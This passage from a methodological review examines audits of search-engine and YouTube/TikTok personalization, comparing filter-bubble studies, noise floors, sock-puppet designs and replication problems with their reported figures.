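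The researchers chose 22 states, 22 counties in Ohio and 15 voting districts in one Ohio county, for a total of 59 places. The districts were about a mile apart and the counties about 100 miles apart. From each place they ran 240 queries, sending each one twice at the same moment. The queries were 33 local terms such as "bank" and "KFC", 87 controversial topics such as "gay marriage" and "offshore drilling", and the names of 120 politicians.

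For local terms such as banks and restaurants, 18% to 34% of results varied by location after the researchers subtracted the noise, and the differences grew with the distance between locations. For controversial topics and politicians, the differences were so close to the noise level that the researchers could not attribute them to location.

The noise floor depended on the query. Two browsers searching for the same local term simultaneously from the same place often got noticeably different pages. About a quarter of this noise came from Google Maps results, usually because only one page included a map. General words such as "school" were noisier than brand names such as "Starbucks". Auditors who measured noise on politicians' names and used that figure for "school" would report personalization that did not exist.

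### Political searches in volunteers' own browsers

New accounts have little history for a search engine to use. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, therefore ran their searches in the browsers of 187 Americans during the month after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. A browser extension searched for the same terms in a normal window and an incognito window, which does not use the person's existing cookies. It started with 21 terms, including "Donald Trump", "republican" and "Russia", and added Google's suggestions for each.

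The researchers defined personalization as one minus the rank-biased overlap of the two lists, with p set at 0.938 to match data on where people click. They describe the personalization they found as relatively low. It was 19.3% higher for people logged in to Google than for people who were not. Democrats, Republicans and others did not differ significantly overall. People with weak opinions of Trump, for or against, had more personalized results than people with strong ones, the opposite of what one would expect if Google were showing committed partisans results that favored their own side.

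Robertson and colleagues did not open a second incognito window, so their scores include noise. The noise matters little when they compare groups, provided it affects all groups equally, but it matters when they compare dates. Scores were 37.6% higher on 20 January than on 17 February. Google may have tailored results more around the inauguration, or its index may have been changing faster as news broke. The incognito and normal windows also share an IP address, so comparing them misses most personalization by location.

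Although personalization was low, the top fifth of domains accounted for 96.1% of all appearances the team recorded.

Haim, Graefe and Brosius tested Google News in *Burst of the Filter Bubble?* (2018), which Damião and colleagues list among the studies that found no significant personalization by political profile. Krafft, Gamer and Zweig cite the Google News study as evidence against filter bubbles in Google searches in *What did you see?* (2019). Their own study is the largest of this kind. Before the German federal election of September 2017, they asked the public to install a browser plug-in that searched for the names of seven parties and nine politicians at fixed hours. People installed it 4,384 times. A fault in the Firefox version gave all its users the same ID, so the team discarded that data. After further cleaning, 1,759 users and about 315,000 lists of results remained.

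Krafft and colleagues measured the room for personalization, which is the average length of a list minus the average number of links that two users had in common. Lists averaged about nine links. The room for personalization ranged from 1.1 to 2.0 links for politicians, and from 2.1 for the AfD, a right-wing party, to 4.4 for the CSU among parties. The CSU figure is slightly above the maximum of four in their abstract.

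These figures are upper limits because they include noise, which the study had no twin accounts to measure. The 16 searches ran within about half an hour, so time differences and carry-over between searches may both have added to the figures. Much of the remaining difference was regional. The CSU stands for election only in Bavaria, and its figure was 4.4 links across all users but 2.6 among users in Berlin. For the Greens, the Berlin figure was 1.8 links out of nine, and 0.6 out of 5.5 after the researchers removed links to local pages, such as those of district branches.

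The order of the links varied much more than which links appeared. In searches for party names, two users had different links in first place 11% of the time and in tenth place 89% of the time. An extra link near the top pushes down everything below it, so a small difference in content can change most of the positions.

Krafft and colleagues conclude that Google had "switched off" one of the main pillars of the filter bubble theory. That is too strong for a study of searches for 16 names by volunteers recruited largely through the news site Spiegel Online. They also left out the Top Stories box, which shows the latest news on some results pages. But for the ordinary links, their conclusion is better supported than the missing controls might suggest, because noise can only have made the possible extent of personalization look larger.

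### DuckDuckGo's test and Google's reply

DuckDuckGo competes with Google and gains if people believe that Google manipulates their results. For *Measuring the "Filter Bubble"*, DuckDuckGo had 87 American volunteers search Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations" at 9 p.m. Eastern time on 24 June 2018. They searched first in private browsing mode while logged out, and then in normal mode. In private mode, 68% of the 76 volunteers on desktop computers got a results page for "gun control" that no one else got, compared with 57% for "immigration" and 92% for "vaccinations". DuckDuckGo concluded that Google tailors results even for people who try to stay anonymous.

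Google replied that the study wrongly assumed any difference must come from personalization. Southern, in *Google Refutes DuckDuckGo's Claims of Creating a "Filter Bubble"*, quotes Google's statement that time and location can cause slight differences and that the study did not appear to have "controlled for [them] effectively". Search Engine Roundtable reproduces posts in which Google called heavily personalized results a myth. Bach (2018), in *Google's 'Filter Bubble' Can Manipulate Your Search Results, Study Suggests*, reports that Google also cited its data centres and its use of recent searches to interpret ambiguous queries.

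DuckDuckGo tried to control for time and location by having everyone search at the same time and replacing links to local websites with a placeholder. But the placeholder does not help if location changes the order of the national links, and volunteers searching at nine o'clock are less closely synchronised than scripts. The volunteers also typed the three queries one after another, so earlier searches could have affected later results. No one ran two identical browsers side by side to measure how much results differ without personalisation. DuckDuckGo dismissed A/B tests as an explanation, arguing that they would leave most people with the same page, but Google runs so many experiments at once that most people could still see different pages.

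The count of unique pages also magnifies small differences. DuckDuckGo counted two pages as different if any ordinary link, news item or video was different or in a different place. For "gun control", it found three versions of the news box and 12 of the video box, which can combine in 36 ways even if the ordinary links are identical. Yet 69 of the 76 people saw the same news box. For "immigration", 42 people saw videos from Today, MSNBC and NBC News, in that order, and 26 saw videos from the same three sources with the first two swapped, so DuckDuckGo's method counts the two groups' pages as different.

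The most useful numbers in the study are the average edit distances between lists of links:

| Search term | Same person, private and normal mode | Two random people, both in private mode |
|---|---|---|
| gun control | 1.03 | 2.89 |
| immigration | 1.38 | 3.28 |
| vaccinations | 2.23 | 4.97 |

A person's results changed by only one or two places between private and normal mode, while the results of two people in private mode differed by more than twice as much. Stored search history therefore doesn't explain most of the variation. Location, data centre, device or A/B tests could, since they tend to stay the same when one person opens a second window. The data also fit DuckDuckGo's explanation that Google recognises people from their IP addresses and browser settings even in private mode. Gabriel Weinberg, DuckDuckGo's chief executive, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) that the "intense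 variation" suggested personalization to a user or device, but without twin searches as a control, nobody can tell how much of it was noise.

### Searches about Israel and Palestine

Damião and colleagues sent queries to Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo between 30 March and 4 May 2024, using automated browsers in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York. The first group of browsers differed only in location, the second also used the main language of each country, and the third also had cookies from visiting 20 news pages. Half the queries were about the conflict, such as "Gaza tunnels", and half were about unrelated subjects, such as "how to tie a tie".

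The paper reports that location significantly affects results, but for Google, changing the country alone made no statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The difference became significant when browser language changed as well. This is a much wider comparison than one between American states, and a person in Tel Aviv with a Hebrew browser and a person in Riyadh with an Arabic one may both be well served by different pages.

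Their finding on browsing history is more surprising, because Google says that it ties personalized results to an account and these browsers had none. The table gives the average difference between lists for the conflict queries, calculated as one minus rank-biased overlap:

| Search engine | Two browsers without history | Conflict-news history vs no history | General-news history vs no history |
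|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| DuckDuckGo | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Yahoo | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

On Google, results in browsers with a history differed from those in browsers without one by about twice the noise floor, which is the difference between two browsers without a history. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, the differences were not significant. Yahoo's browsers with a history differed from those without one by no more than its noise floor, but without the first column, which shows the noise floor, Yahoo would seem to personalize more than Google. DuckDuckGo's results for two identical browsers varied more than twice as much as Google's.

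The Google result conflicts with the null result of 2012–13, though the engine may have changed since. But it is not strong evidence of a filter bubble. A history of reading about films and recipes changed the results almost as much as a history of reading about the war, so the cause may be having cookies at all more than the interests they reveal. The baseline is also small, at two browsers per country with no history. When the researchers compared the third group with the second, adding history made no significant difference on Google.

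Damião and colleagues also asked paid workers and OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which side each news article favoured. Articles among Google's top three results were more often pro-Israel than articles on the page as a whole, and pro-Palestinian articles were especially scarce near the top in Israel and New York. However, GPT-4o and the workers disagreed considerably, and GPT-4o rated many more articles neutral than the workers did.

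### Who chooses the queries

In all these studies the researchers chose the queries, or at least the starting points. Hannák and colleagues left out searches for a particular website, since these have one right answer. Krafft and colleagues used only names, and a party's name is likely to bring up the party's own site for everyone. Damião and colleagues took topics from an organisation that tracks disinformation and had ChatGPT expand them into queries. Some of these queries, such as "Palestinian nurse claims Hamas steals food and medicine from al-Shifa Hospital", already contain one side's account. Different queries could have produced a different level of personalization in any of these audits.

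Sending identical queries also misses differences in wording, because people with different politics may phrase the same question differently. Google can influence the wording too, through its search suggestions. When Robertson and colleagues typed "China", the search box offered 69 different suggestions across their participants, while "2017 US President" produced the same four for everyone. Volunteers who follow different suggestions could see different results even if Google ranked the results for each query identically for everyone.

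Fixed queries remain useful because an auditor can send the same list again after each change to the engine. Li and colleagues' 2026 audit of Baidu and Google used fixed queries to study AI-written answers. The older results for ordinary links need rechecking because Google has since invited users to connect their email, files and other personal data to parts of its search service. Hannák and colleagues' test accounts had no such data to connect.

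## Automated viewers on YouTube

The YouTube homepage depends mainly on what the viewer has watched, so an auditor who wants to test it has to supply a viewing history, usually by having a sock puppet watch videos first. The first large audits of political recommendations on YouTube used no viewing history, and they reached opposite conclusions about whether the recommendations lead people toward extreme politics.

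### Two crawls with no viewing history

Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, sorted 349 channels into mainstream media and three political communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" is a loose group of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ. The "Alt-lite" rejects the label of white supremacy but flirts with its ideas, and the "Alt-right" openly favours a white ethnostate. Between May and July 2019 the team collected about 2.5 million recommended videos and 14,283 recommended channels, then simulated viewers following these recommendations. The simulated viewers easily reached the Alt-lite from the Intellectual Dark Web. They could reach the Alt-right only through the related channels listed on channel pages, not through the suggestions beside a video.

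In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) labelled 816 channels from across the whole political spectrum with tags such as "Partisan Left", "Conspiracy" and "White Identitarian". They recorded the recommendations beside the channels' videos every day and worked out which groups of channels gained or lost traffic. They concluded that YouTube steers viewers away from extremist videos and toward mainstream media and cable news, especially left-leaning and neutral channels.

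These findings can both be true, because a rare path to the Alt-right can exist even if most traffic goes the other way. Ribeiro and colleagues asked whether such a path existed, while Ledwich and Zaitsev asked where most of the traffic went. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), an early version of Haroon and colleagues' audit, compares the two datasets. By its count, about 5% of the pathways in Ribeiro and colleagues' data led from moderate to extreme channels, compared with 16% in Ledwich and Zaitsev's (11% to the left and 5% to the right). The share was therefore larger in the study that found most traffic going the other way, though the two studies defined "extreme" differently.

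Ribeiro and colleagues' main evidence of radicalization came from 72 million comments. They found that among people who had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos in 2017, about 12% of those they could still trace commented on an Alt-right video the next year. Ledwich and Zaitsev objected that few viewers comment at all. The most popular video by the psychologist Jordan Peterson had 4.7 million views and ten thousand comments. Some people also comment only to pick a fight, and comments record engagement, not what YouTube recommended.

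Neither team could observe personalization, because neither used an account with a watch history. Ribeiro and colleagues never logged in, and they visited channels in random order so that one visit would not influence the next. Ledwich and Zaitsev used an anonymous account that had watched nothing. They thought this mattered little, since it would be odd for YouTube to treat anonymous and logged-in viewers very differently. McCann, in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, replied that their result holds only for people who are new to the platform. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, an early experiment that did include personalization, compared YouTube, Reddit and the social network Gab and found recommendations promoting extreme content only on YouTube.

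### 100,000 trained puppets

Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 puppets in five groups, from very left to very right. Each puppet watched 100 videos picked at random from its group's pool, for 30 seconds each. The puppets stayed signed out because Google asks for phone verification to open an account, so YouTube tracked them through cookies. The researchers then saved each puppet's homepage and, starting from a random video in its training set, followed the "up next" suggestion 20 times in a row, as YouTube's autoplay does.

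The shares for the two most partisan groups give a fuller picture of the homepage than the slopes of 0.58 for the top item and 0.36 for the first eight:

| Homepage recommendations | Very-left puppets | Very-right puppets |
|---|---|---|
| Top item from the same category | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| Top item from the same side | 77% | 81.7% |
| Top item from the opposite side | 16.2% | 8.3% |
| First eight from the same category | 33.6% | 48.0% |
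| First eight from the same side | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| First eight from the opposite side | 23.0% | 14.3% |

Whether these homepages count as narrowed depends on the comparison. Very-left puppets were trained entirely on very-left videos, but only a third of their first eight recommendations were very left, so their homepages were more varied than their viewing histories. However, puppets trained on centrist videos got a clearly different mix, so the partisan puppets' histories had made their homepages more one-sided than they would otherwise have been. Ledwich and Zaitsev's guess that history would change little was therefore wrong about the homepage.

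In a smaller test, the researchers trained about thirty puppets only on MSNBC, a left-leaning news channel, and about thirty only on Fox News, a right-leaning one. The top recommendation nearly always matched the channel's politics, but only 23 of the 184 homepage videos for the MSNBC group came from MSNBC, and only 21 of the 176 for the Fox group came from Fox. An audit that counted only sources would have found variety and missed how little the political slant varied.

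On the trails, the share of very-right videos for very-right puppets was 1.7 times its starting level after one step and about 1.3 times that level after 20. The share of very-left videos for very-left puppets stayed roughly flat.

Haroon and colleagues found no meaningful rise in extremity along the trails. The average slant moved from −0.75 to −0.79 among very-left puppets and from +0.77 to +0.79 among very-right puppets. These changes were statistically significant but tiny. Large changes were hardly possible, because the researchers averaged only over videos in the puppet's own category. Every very-right video, for example, scores between +0.6 and +1. The measure can therefore show drift within a category but not a centrist puppet being led out of the centre. The result is good evidence that very-right puppets did not move from strongly partisan videos to the most partisan ones, but weaker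 evidence about the other puppets.

The researchers also counted recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier studies had listed as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. These channels supplied 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and a peak of 2.5% at the tenth. The share then fell, probably because fewer of the channels deep in the trail were on any of the lists. Overall, 36.1% of puppets were shown at least one such recommendation, ranging from 32% of left and centre puppets to 40% of very-right ones. The abstract uses the overall figure, while the "over 32%" in the discussion refers to the low end of that range.

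Although only a small share of recommendations came from listed channels, they reached a third of the puppets because each trail produced many recommendations. The published totals work out at about 80 recommendations per puppet, including an average of 0.9 from listed channels. Puppets that received any from listed channels received about two and a half on average. The lists are also broad, so a listed channel is not necessarily a white nationalist one. They include categories such as "Socialist" and "Religious Conservative", as well as the Intellectual Dark Web, a group in which Ribeiro and colleagues had placed the podcaster Joe Rogan.

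Haroon and colleagues had no data on how often real people accept every suggestion, as these puppets did. The audit is also old, since the journal received the paper in August 2022.

Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, question Haroon and colleagues' assumption that only watch history personalizes a signed-out puppet's recommendations. They point out that Google also collects data from the many news sites that carry its trackers. Their paper mostly describes the design of an audit. Puppets watch one sports video, then visit 20 news articles a day for five days and return to the YouTube homepage each day. Some use Chrome with its default settings, and others use Brave, a browser that blocks trackers. The only result so far comes from 100 puppets. Recommended videos became slightly more similar to claims that fact-checkers had rated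 false, by 0.0134 in cosine similarity, in the browser that allowed tracking but not in the private browser. This increase could come from videos that debunk the claims. The researchers have not yet measured political slant.

### Into and out of misinformation

*An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021), from the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia, tested whether a viewer could get out of a bubble as well as into one. In March 2021, the team ran ten logged-in puppets on each of five conspiracy theories. Each puppet watched 40 videos that promoted a theory and then 40 that debunked it, for up to half an hour per video. The team labelled the recommended videos by hand as +1 if they promoted the theory, −1 if they debunked or mocked it, and 0 if they were neutral. The team needed ten puppets per topic because two runs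 with the same set-up shared only about 70% of their recommended videos.

The table gives the average score of the ten videos at the top of the list beside the one playing:

| Topic | At the start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
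| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |

Only the 9/11 and vaccine scores rose significantly after the promoting videos. The share of promoting videos rose from 14% to 43% for 9/11 and from 2% to 13% for vaccines. The moon-landing score fell, but not significantly. The debunking videos then lowered the score on every topic, significantly on all but the moon landing. The 9/11 list only returned to its starting level, while the vaccine, chemtrail and flat-earth lists ended with less misinformation than they started with.

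Watching conspiracy videos did not put more misinformation in the puppets' search results, and the results for flat-earth searches improved. A viewer with this history would have got better information by typing a query than by following the suggestions beside the video.

Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, used a classifier with 82% accuracy to label the remaining videos, so they could follow the whole run instead of a few points in it. On most topics, debunking videos became much more common straight after the puppet watched its first one, even though it had already watched forty other videos. The researchers take this as a sign that recommendations depend heavily on what the viewer is watching now.

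*YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions* (Habib and Nithyanand, 2025) used puppets that chose their own videos. Each puppet had an emotional preference, such as anger or grievance, and picked the recommended videos that matched it. YouTube then recommended more videos of the same tone. But recommendations based only on the current video, without any watch history, often matched the preference even more closely than personalized ones. Some of the narrowing in a puppet's recommendations may therefore come from the current video alone, and a new visitor watching that video would see it too.

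Srba and colleagues define a filter bubble as "a decrease in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time", but they measure the proportion of misinformation, which can rise along with diversity. The 9/11 lists went from 83% neutral and 14% promoting to 56% neutral and 43% promoting by the end of the first phase. This is a more even mix of stances, with entropy rising from about 0.8 bits to 1.1. The puppets were getting more false claims, which is a good reason to worry, but on this measure their recommendations had not become more alike.

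The team compared its results with a 2019 audit by Eslam Hussein and colleagues that used the same topics. It found no significant change overall, even though YouTube had promised improvements. Among the first six recommendations, the share of debunking videos rose from 23% to 40% for the moon landing but fell from 29% to 9% for vaccines. Tomlein and colleagues suspect that these shifts came more from new videos than from changes to YouTube's code. The Covid-19 pandemic had changed what people posted about vaccines, and some searches for chemtrails now returned a song by Lana Del Rey.

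### What a new viewer gets

An audit without a viewing history can show what YouTube offers before it has any data about the viewer. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study the 2022 French presidential campaign. From 17 January to 10 April, automated viewers opened YouTube's French news section more than 12,000 times with no cookies, picked a video at random, watched for about five minutes and let autoplay choose four more. The team saved 1.31 million recommendations and labelled the thousand most frequent sources.

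Recommendations for television, radio, newspapers and news sites fell from about 210,000 at the first step of the trail to 150,000 at the fifth, while those for independent creators and politicians with their own channels rose from 51,000 to 65,000. Established outlets had about 80% of the labelled recommendations at the first step and still had 70% at the fifth, which fits poorly with the paper's description of the system as favouring independent creators from the outset.

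Among politicians' channels, those of the far left and far right received almost all the recommendations. The paper reports 444,116 recommendations for the far left in one place, but its statistical models include only 303,000 for all creators. The higher figure cannot be right if politicians are a subset of creators, as the method states. The models include about 88,000 recommendations for the far left and about 15,000 for the far right, against roughly a thousand for the moderate left, centre and moderate right combined.

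This large imbalance may not come from the recommender. Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how many videos each camp had posted, and the labelled sources included only five channels from the moderate left and two from the centre. They also gave a political label only to creators' channels, so an interview with a centrist candidate on a television channel counted as television. A candidate who relied on broadcasters would barely appear in the political data.

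Autoplay was also more likely to recommend a video from the same kind of channel as the one just watched. After a puppet watched a radio station's video, the odds of another radio recommendation were about 32 times higher than the baseline. After a video from an independent creator, the odds of another creator were about 4.6 times higher. Since autoplay started from a video chosen at random, these effects come from the current session, not from a long-term profile.

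Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026), in *Empire Amplifier*, studied the language of recommendations in Kyrgyzstan, where many parents fear YouTube is teaching their children Russian at the expense of Kyrgyz. The homepage showed new visitors about as many Russian videos as Kyrgyz ones, both in the capital, Bishkek, and in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. Location seems to have made no difference, although it is one of the few things YouTube can know about a new viewer.

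### Hobbies and languages

In the next part of the Kyrgyz audit, puppets watched ten videos for about five minutes each and then followed recommendations for eight steps. Puppets that had watched Russian children's videos got mostly Russian videos throughout, and puppets that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults got mostly Kyrgyz ones. Puppets that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos got more Kyrgyz videos than any other kind at the first step, but by the eighth, English videos and videos without words each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones.

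The parents in this case wanted narrow recommendations that stayed in Kyrgyz. A shortage of videos is an unlikely explanation for the shift away from Kyrgyz, since two channels alone carried more than 1,300 hours of Kyrgyz children's programmes. Escher and colleagues describe the outcome as YouTube spreading Russian influence, and their search tests support that, because terms spelled the same in both languages returned mostly Russian videos. In the browsing test, though, the significant drift was toward English and wordless videos, so Russian was not the main replacement for Kyrgyz there.

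For *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), an organisation that studies extremism, examined how much of a YouTube homepage one hobby comes to fill. Analysts opened three Google accounts for fictional American men aged 29 or 30, one devoted to cryptocurrency, one to the video game Minecraft and one to male stand-up comedians. Each account watched and liked at least 150 videos on its subject, then played the whole list three more times. A program saved the homepage every 15 minutes for two weeks.

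Roughly half to two-thirds of the recommendations concerned the account's own interest or a related one. The range is 49% to 62% in the report's summary and 49% to 68% in its findings, with gaming highest. The daily share never fell below 30%. News and politics made up 3% to 8% of recommendations, from outlets as different as Fox News and MSNBC. ISD found no rabbit hole and no notable amount of extremist material.

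During the two weeks, the accounts recorded recommendations without clicking on any, so ISD did not test how clicks shape later recommendations. The last result shows that YouTube did not push extreme videos on men who had watched only gaming, comedy or cryptocurrency, but it does not show what would have happened if they had started clicking. ISD also used only one account for each subject, so we can't tell how much of the difference between gaming and comedy was noise.

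### Viewers with mixed tastes

A history of nothing but very-right videos, or nothing but Minecraft, is useful because it gives YouTube a clear signal. If the recommendations had not responded to that, they would probably not have responded to a weaker one. But most people watch a mixture of videos, mostly unrelated to politics. Neither Haroon and colleagues nor Tomlein and colleagues report a puppet that watched, say, five political videos among 95 about cooking and football.

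Haroon and colleagues ran a small test of whether viewers with mixed histories are shown the average of what one-sided viewers are shown. They trained about thirty puppets on videos that were 40% very left, 20% centre and 40% very right. The average slant of this history is close to zero, but the puppets' homepages leaned heavily right. The researchers infer that very-right videos influence the system more than very-left ones.

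The lean may instead come from what is popular or plentiful on YouTube, whatever the viewer has watched. Puppets trained only on centrist videos also got a right-leaning homepage, with 44% of top items on the right and about 26% on the left. Puppets with a non-political history could distinguish between these explanations. Under either explanation, the slopes from puppets trained on a single ideology would have given the wrong prediction for a balanced viewer.

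The Kyrgyz audit tested a more realistic mixed history, that of a phone a parent uses and then hands to a child. The puppets watched ten videos for adults, paused for five minutes and watched ten for children. When both sets were in Kyrgyz, Kyrgyz stayed ahead of Russian and English in the recommendations at all eight steps, without the decline seen on the child's own device. A Kyrgyz-speaking parent's history also raised the number of Kyrgyz recommendations for a child who had watched Russian videos, so the parent's earlier viewing still affected recommendations after the child's.

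Tomlein's puppets also had a mixed history, but they watched all the conspiracy videos before any of the debunking ones. Experiments on the audit method suggest that YouTube gives recent videos extra weight. If so, someone who alternated between the two kinds might get quite different recommendations from the same 80 videos. Real viewers also stop videos, skip them and ignore recommendations. Researchers can mimic them more closely by giving puppets real people's histories, as they do with counterfactual bots.

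## Experiments on the audit method itself

When two audits of YouTube disagree, the cause may be a change in the platform or a difference in the researchers' methods, and it is hard to tell which. Haroon and colleagues found that even sock puppets with centrist histories got right-leaning homepages, while Ibrahim and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the algorithm leans left in the United States. The two teams maintained their puppets' accounts differently, watched different shares of each video and started from different seed videos. Chandio and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by running the same YouTube audit many times and changing one setting at a time.

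### Comparing whole trees

In a recommendation tree, the seed video is the root, the videos YouTube suggests beside it are the first branches, and the suggestions beside each of those are the next. YouTube offered at least 40 suggestions per video, so a tree ten steps deep has at least 40¹⁰ paths, or about ten quadrillion. A puppet also cannot go back and try another branch, because YouTube has already registered what it watched. The team therefore sampled five paths per tree and gave each its own identically trained puppet. One puppet always took the top suggestion, one always took the last, and three followed preselected routes that favoured suggestions near the top.

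Each puppet first watched 32 training videos. The niche set came from Reddit forums on fringe subjects such as the flat earth and averaged 25,000 views per video. The mainstream set contained popular videos on the same subjects and averaged 5.9 million views per video. The puppet then watched one of two seed videos, which had 7,100 and 3.8 million views.

Like Hannák and colleagues in their Google audit, the team searched from one location and fixed the server address. They also synchronised the crawls so that puppets with the two settings reached the same position in their trees within a few seconds of each other.

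At each position, the team recorded the average views of the suggested videos, the entropy of their channels and an embedding of their titles and descriptions. They then compared trees position by position, usually with four trees for each setting, and subtracted the noise between trees with the same setting. They recalculated the remaining effect on a million random resamples of the data, reported the range that held the middle 95% of the results, and called the effect significant if this range excluded zero.

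Two groups of four trees, both with the mainstream training videos and the mainstream seed, averaged 7.15 million and 10.71 million views per suggested video. This noise was larger than any effect the team found from changing the seed or the training videos. Synchronised pairs, unlike settings run in different weeks, guard against such swings if they come from changes over time.

### One recent video against 32 older ones

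The table shows the effect of switching from niche to mainstream videos in either the seed or the training set. The last column shows how much the switch changed the similarity of the suggested videos' subjects, so a more negative number means a bigger change of subject.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Views (millions) | Channel entropy (bits) | Content similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
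| Seed video | Mainstream training | 1.51 | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| Seed video | Niche training | 2.87 | 0.28 | −0.06 |
| 32 training videos | Mainstream seed | 0.84 | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| 32 training videos | Niche seed | 1.82 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.06 |

On average, changing the single seed video had more effect than changing all 32 training videos. Chandio and colleagues call this recency bias, meaning YouTube gives the latest videos far more weight than older ones. This result fits what Srba and colleagues saw when their puppets watched a first debunking video.

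However, the design favored finding a larger effect from the seed than from the training videos. The two training sets covered the same subjects and differed mainly in popularity, while the team chose two seeds that differed in both subject and popularity. A seed from a new subject would probably change the subjects of the suggestions more. The experiment also used only one seed of each kind, and the seed's effect was not larger in every comparison. Changing the training videos before a niche seed moved views by 1.82 million, more than changing the seed did after mainstream training.

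Older videos also kept some influence. In another comparison, the team deleted some puppets' watch history after training. The view counts of the suggested videos shifted by 2.65 million, about as much as a change of seed could produce, and the videos' subjects changed too. The effect on channel entropy, 0.26 bits, was not significant.

The seed significantly affected entropy only when both the history and the seed were niche. The effective number of channels was then about a sixth lower than with a mainstream seed. Chandio and colleagues suggest that few creators cover these subjects. If so, part of the narrowing comes from what is available on YouTube.

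Moving along the trail changed the suggestions more than any choice at its start. Across all 96 trees, average channel entropy fell by 1.47 bits, from 4.59 to 3.12, or from about 24 effective channels to nine. The reported effect is smaller, at 1.14 bits with a range of 1.05 to 1.24, because the team subtracted the noise here too. This is cautious, since chance raises entropy in some trees and lowers it in others, so its effects largely cancel out in an average. Even a fall of 1.14 bits divides the effective number of channels by 2.2.

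The suggested videos also became less popular, with average views falling from 13.7 million at the first step to 6.0 million at the tenth. The trails narrowed by source, but the team did not measure whether they also became more partisan. Two auditors who stopped at different depths on the same day would report quite different levels of variety.

### What "no significant difference" supports

Each puppet's Google account cost the team eight dollars a month, and one audit can take thousands of hours of machine time if puppets watch every video to the end. The team therefore tested several shortcuts. Puppets that were signed out but kept YouTube's cookies got much the same suggestions as logged-in ones. Watching less of each video made no significant difference, nor did loading a link directly instead of clicking on it.

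These results would support designs like that of Haroon and colleagues, which used signed-out puppets and 30-second viewings. The team suggests that YouTube may count a video as watched after about 30 seconds, so the percentage of the video watched hardly matters after that.

But a test can miss a real difference if it is too small. The table gives the 95% range for each effect.

| Comparison | Views (millions) | Channel entropy (bits) |
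|---|---|---|
| Logged in or cookies only | −0.90 to 0.99 | −0.11 to 0.31 |
| Watching 100% or 50% | −0.86 to 0.28 | −0.23 to 0.22 |
| Watching 50% or 25% | −3.52 to 1.53 | −0.41 to 0.15 |
| Watching 25% or 10% | −2.10 to 0.43 | −0.56 to 0.12 |
| Clicking or loading the link | −0.59 to 0.64 | −0.20 to 0.11 |

To show that two settings are equivalent, a researcher chooses a margin below which a difference would not matter and checks that the whole range lies inside it. Chandio and colleagues set no margin, but their smallest significant effects, 0.84 million views and 0.28 bits, would be reasonable ones. With those margins, only loading the link passes on both measures. Using cookies just misses on both, and watching half of each video just misses on views. For smaller shares of each video, the entropy range reaches −0.56 bits, twice the seed effect that the team treated as real. The team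 compared only neighbouring shares, so it did not test 10% against 100%.

Four trees for each setting give only 16 pairs of trees to compare, and resampling them a million times adds no new data. The cookie and click shortcuts are probably safe for measuring large effects, such as the fall in entropy along a trail, but they are riskier for detecting a difference of a few tenths of a bit.

The team reports no significant difference between always taking the top suggestion and always taking the last, but the range for content similarity (−0.08 to −0.03) excludes zero, so the choice did affect which subjects came up. They also suggest that auditors could reuse an account after clearing its history. They showed that clearing the history changes what YouTube suggests, but did not compare a cleared account with a new one.

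### Repeating an audit three years later

Each of these tests describes YouTube at one time. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated earlier studies of TikTok in January and February 2025, including an audit Boeker and Urman published in 2022, to find out how long an audit's results last (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). The work took roughly nine person-months.

Much of that time was spent getting the audits to run. One earlier team's published code lacked the layout of its database, and the link to another team's code did not work. The original puppets had followed a sports event that was long over. About one item in 20 was now a livestream and one in four was an advertisement, so the code had to handle both. TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times, and the structure differed between countries.

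TikTok banned five accounts toward the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, and it banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team could not work there. The proxy servers, which relay traffic so that it appears to come from another place, may have caused the bans, as some were not in the country the provider claimed.

Search engine audits become outdated in the same way. In *Scaling up Search Engine Audits*, Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021) ran automated browsers on eight search engines and warned that such tools need constant maintenance because websites keep changing. They knew of four earlier audits that had published their code. Two of these, including the one by Hannák and colleagues, depended on PhantomJS, a browser tool that is no longer in development.

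When the TikTok audits did run, several findings had changed:

| Finding | Earlier audits | Re-run in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two identical accounts' feeds | 35% | 10% |
| User action with the most influence | Following a creator | Watching a video |
| Effect of watching more than 75% of a video | Little further effect | Strong effect when watched four times over |
| Share of videos that matched the account's interests | 30% to 50% | About 36% |

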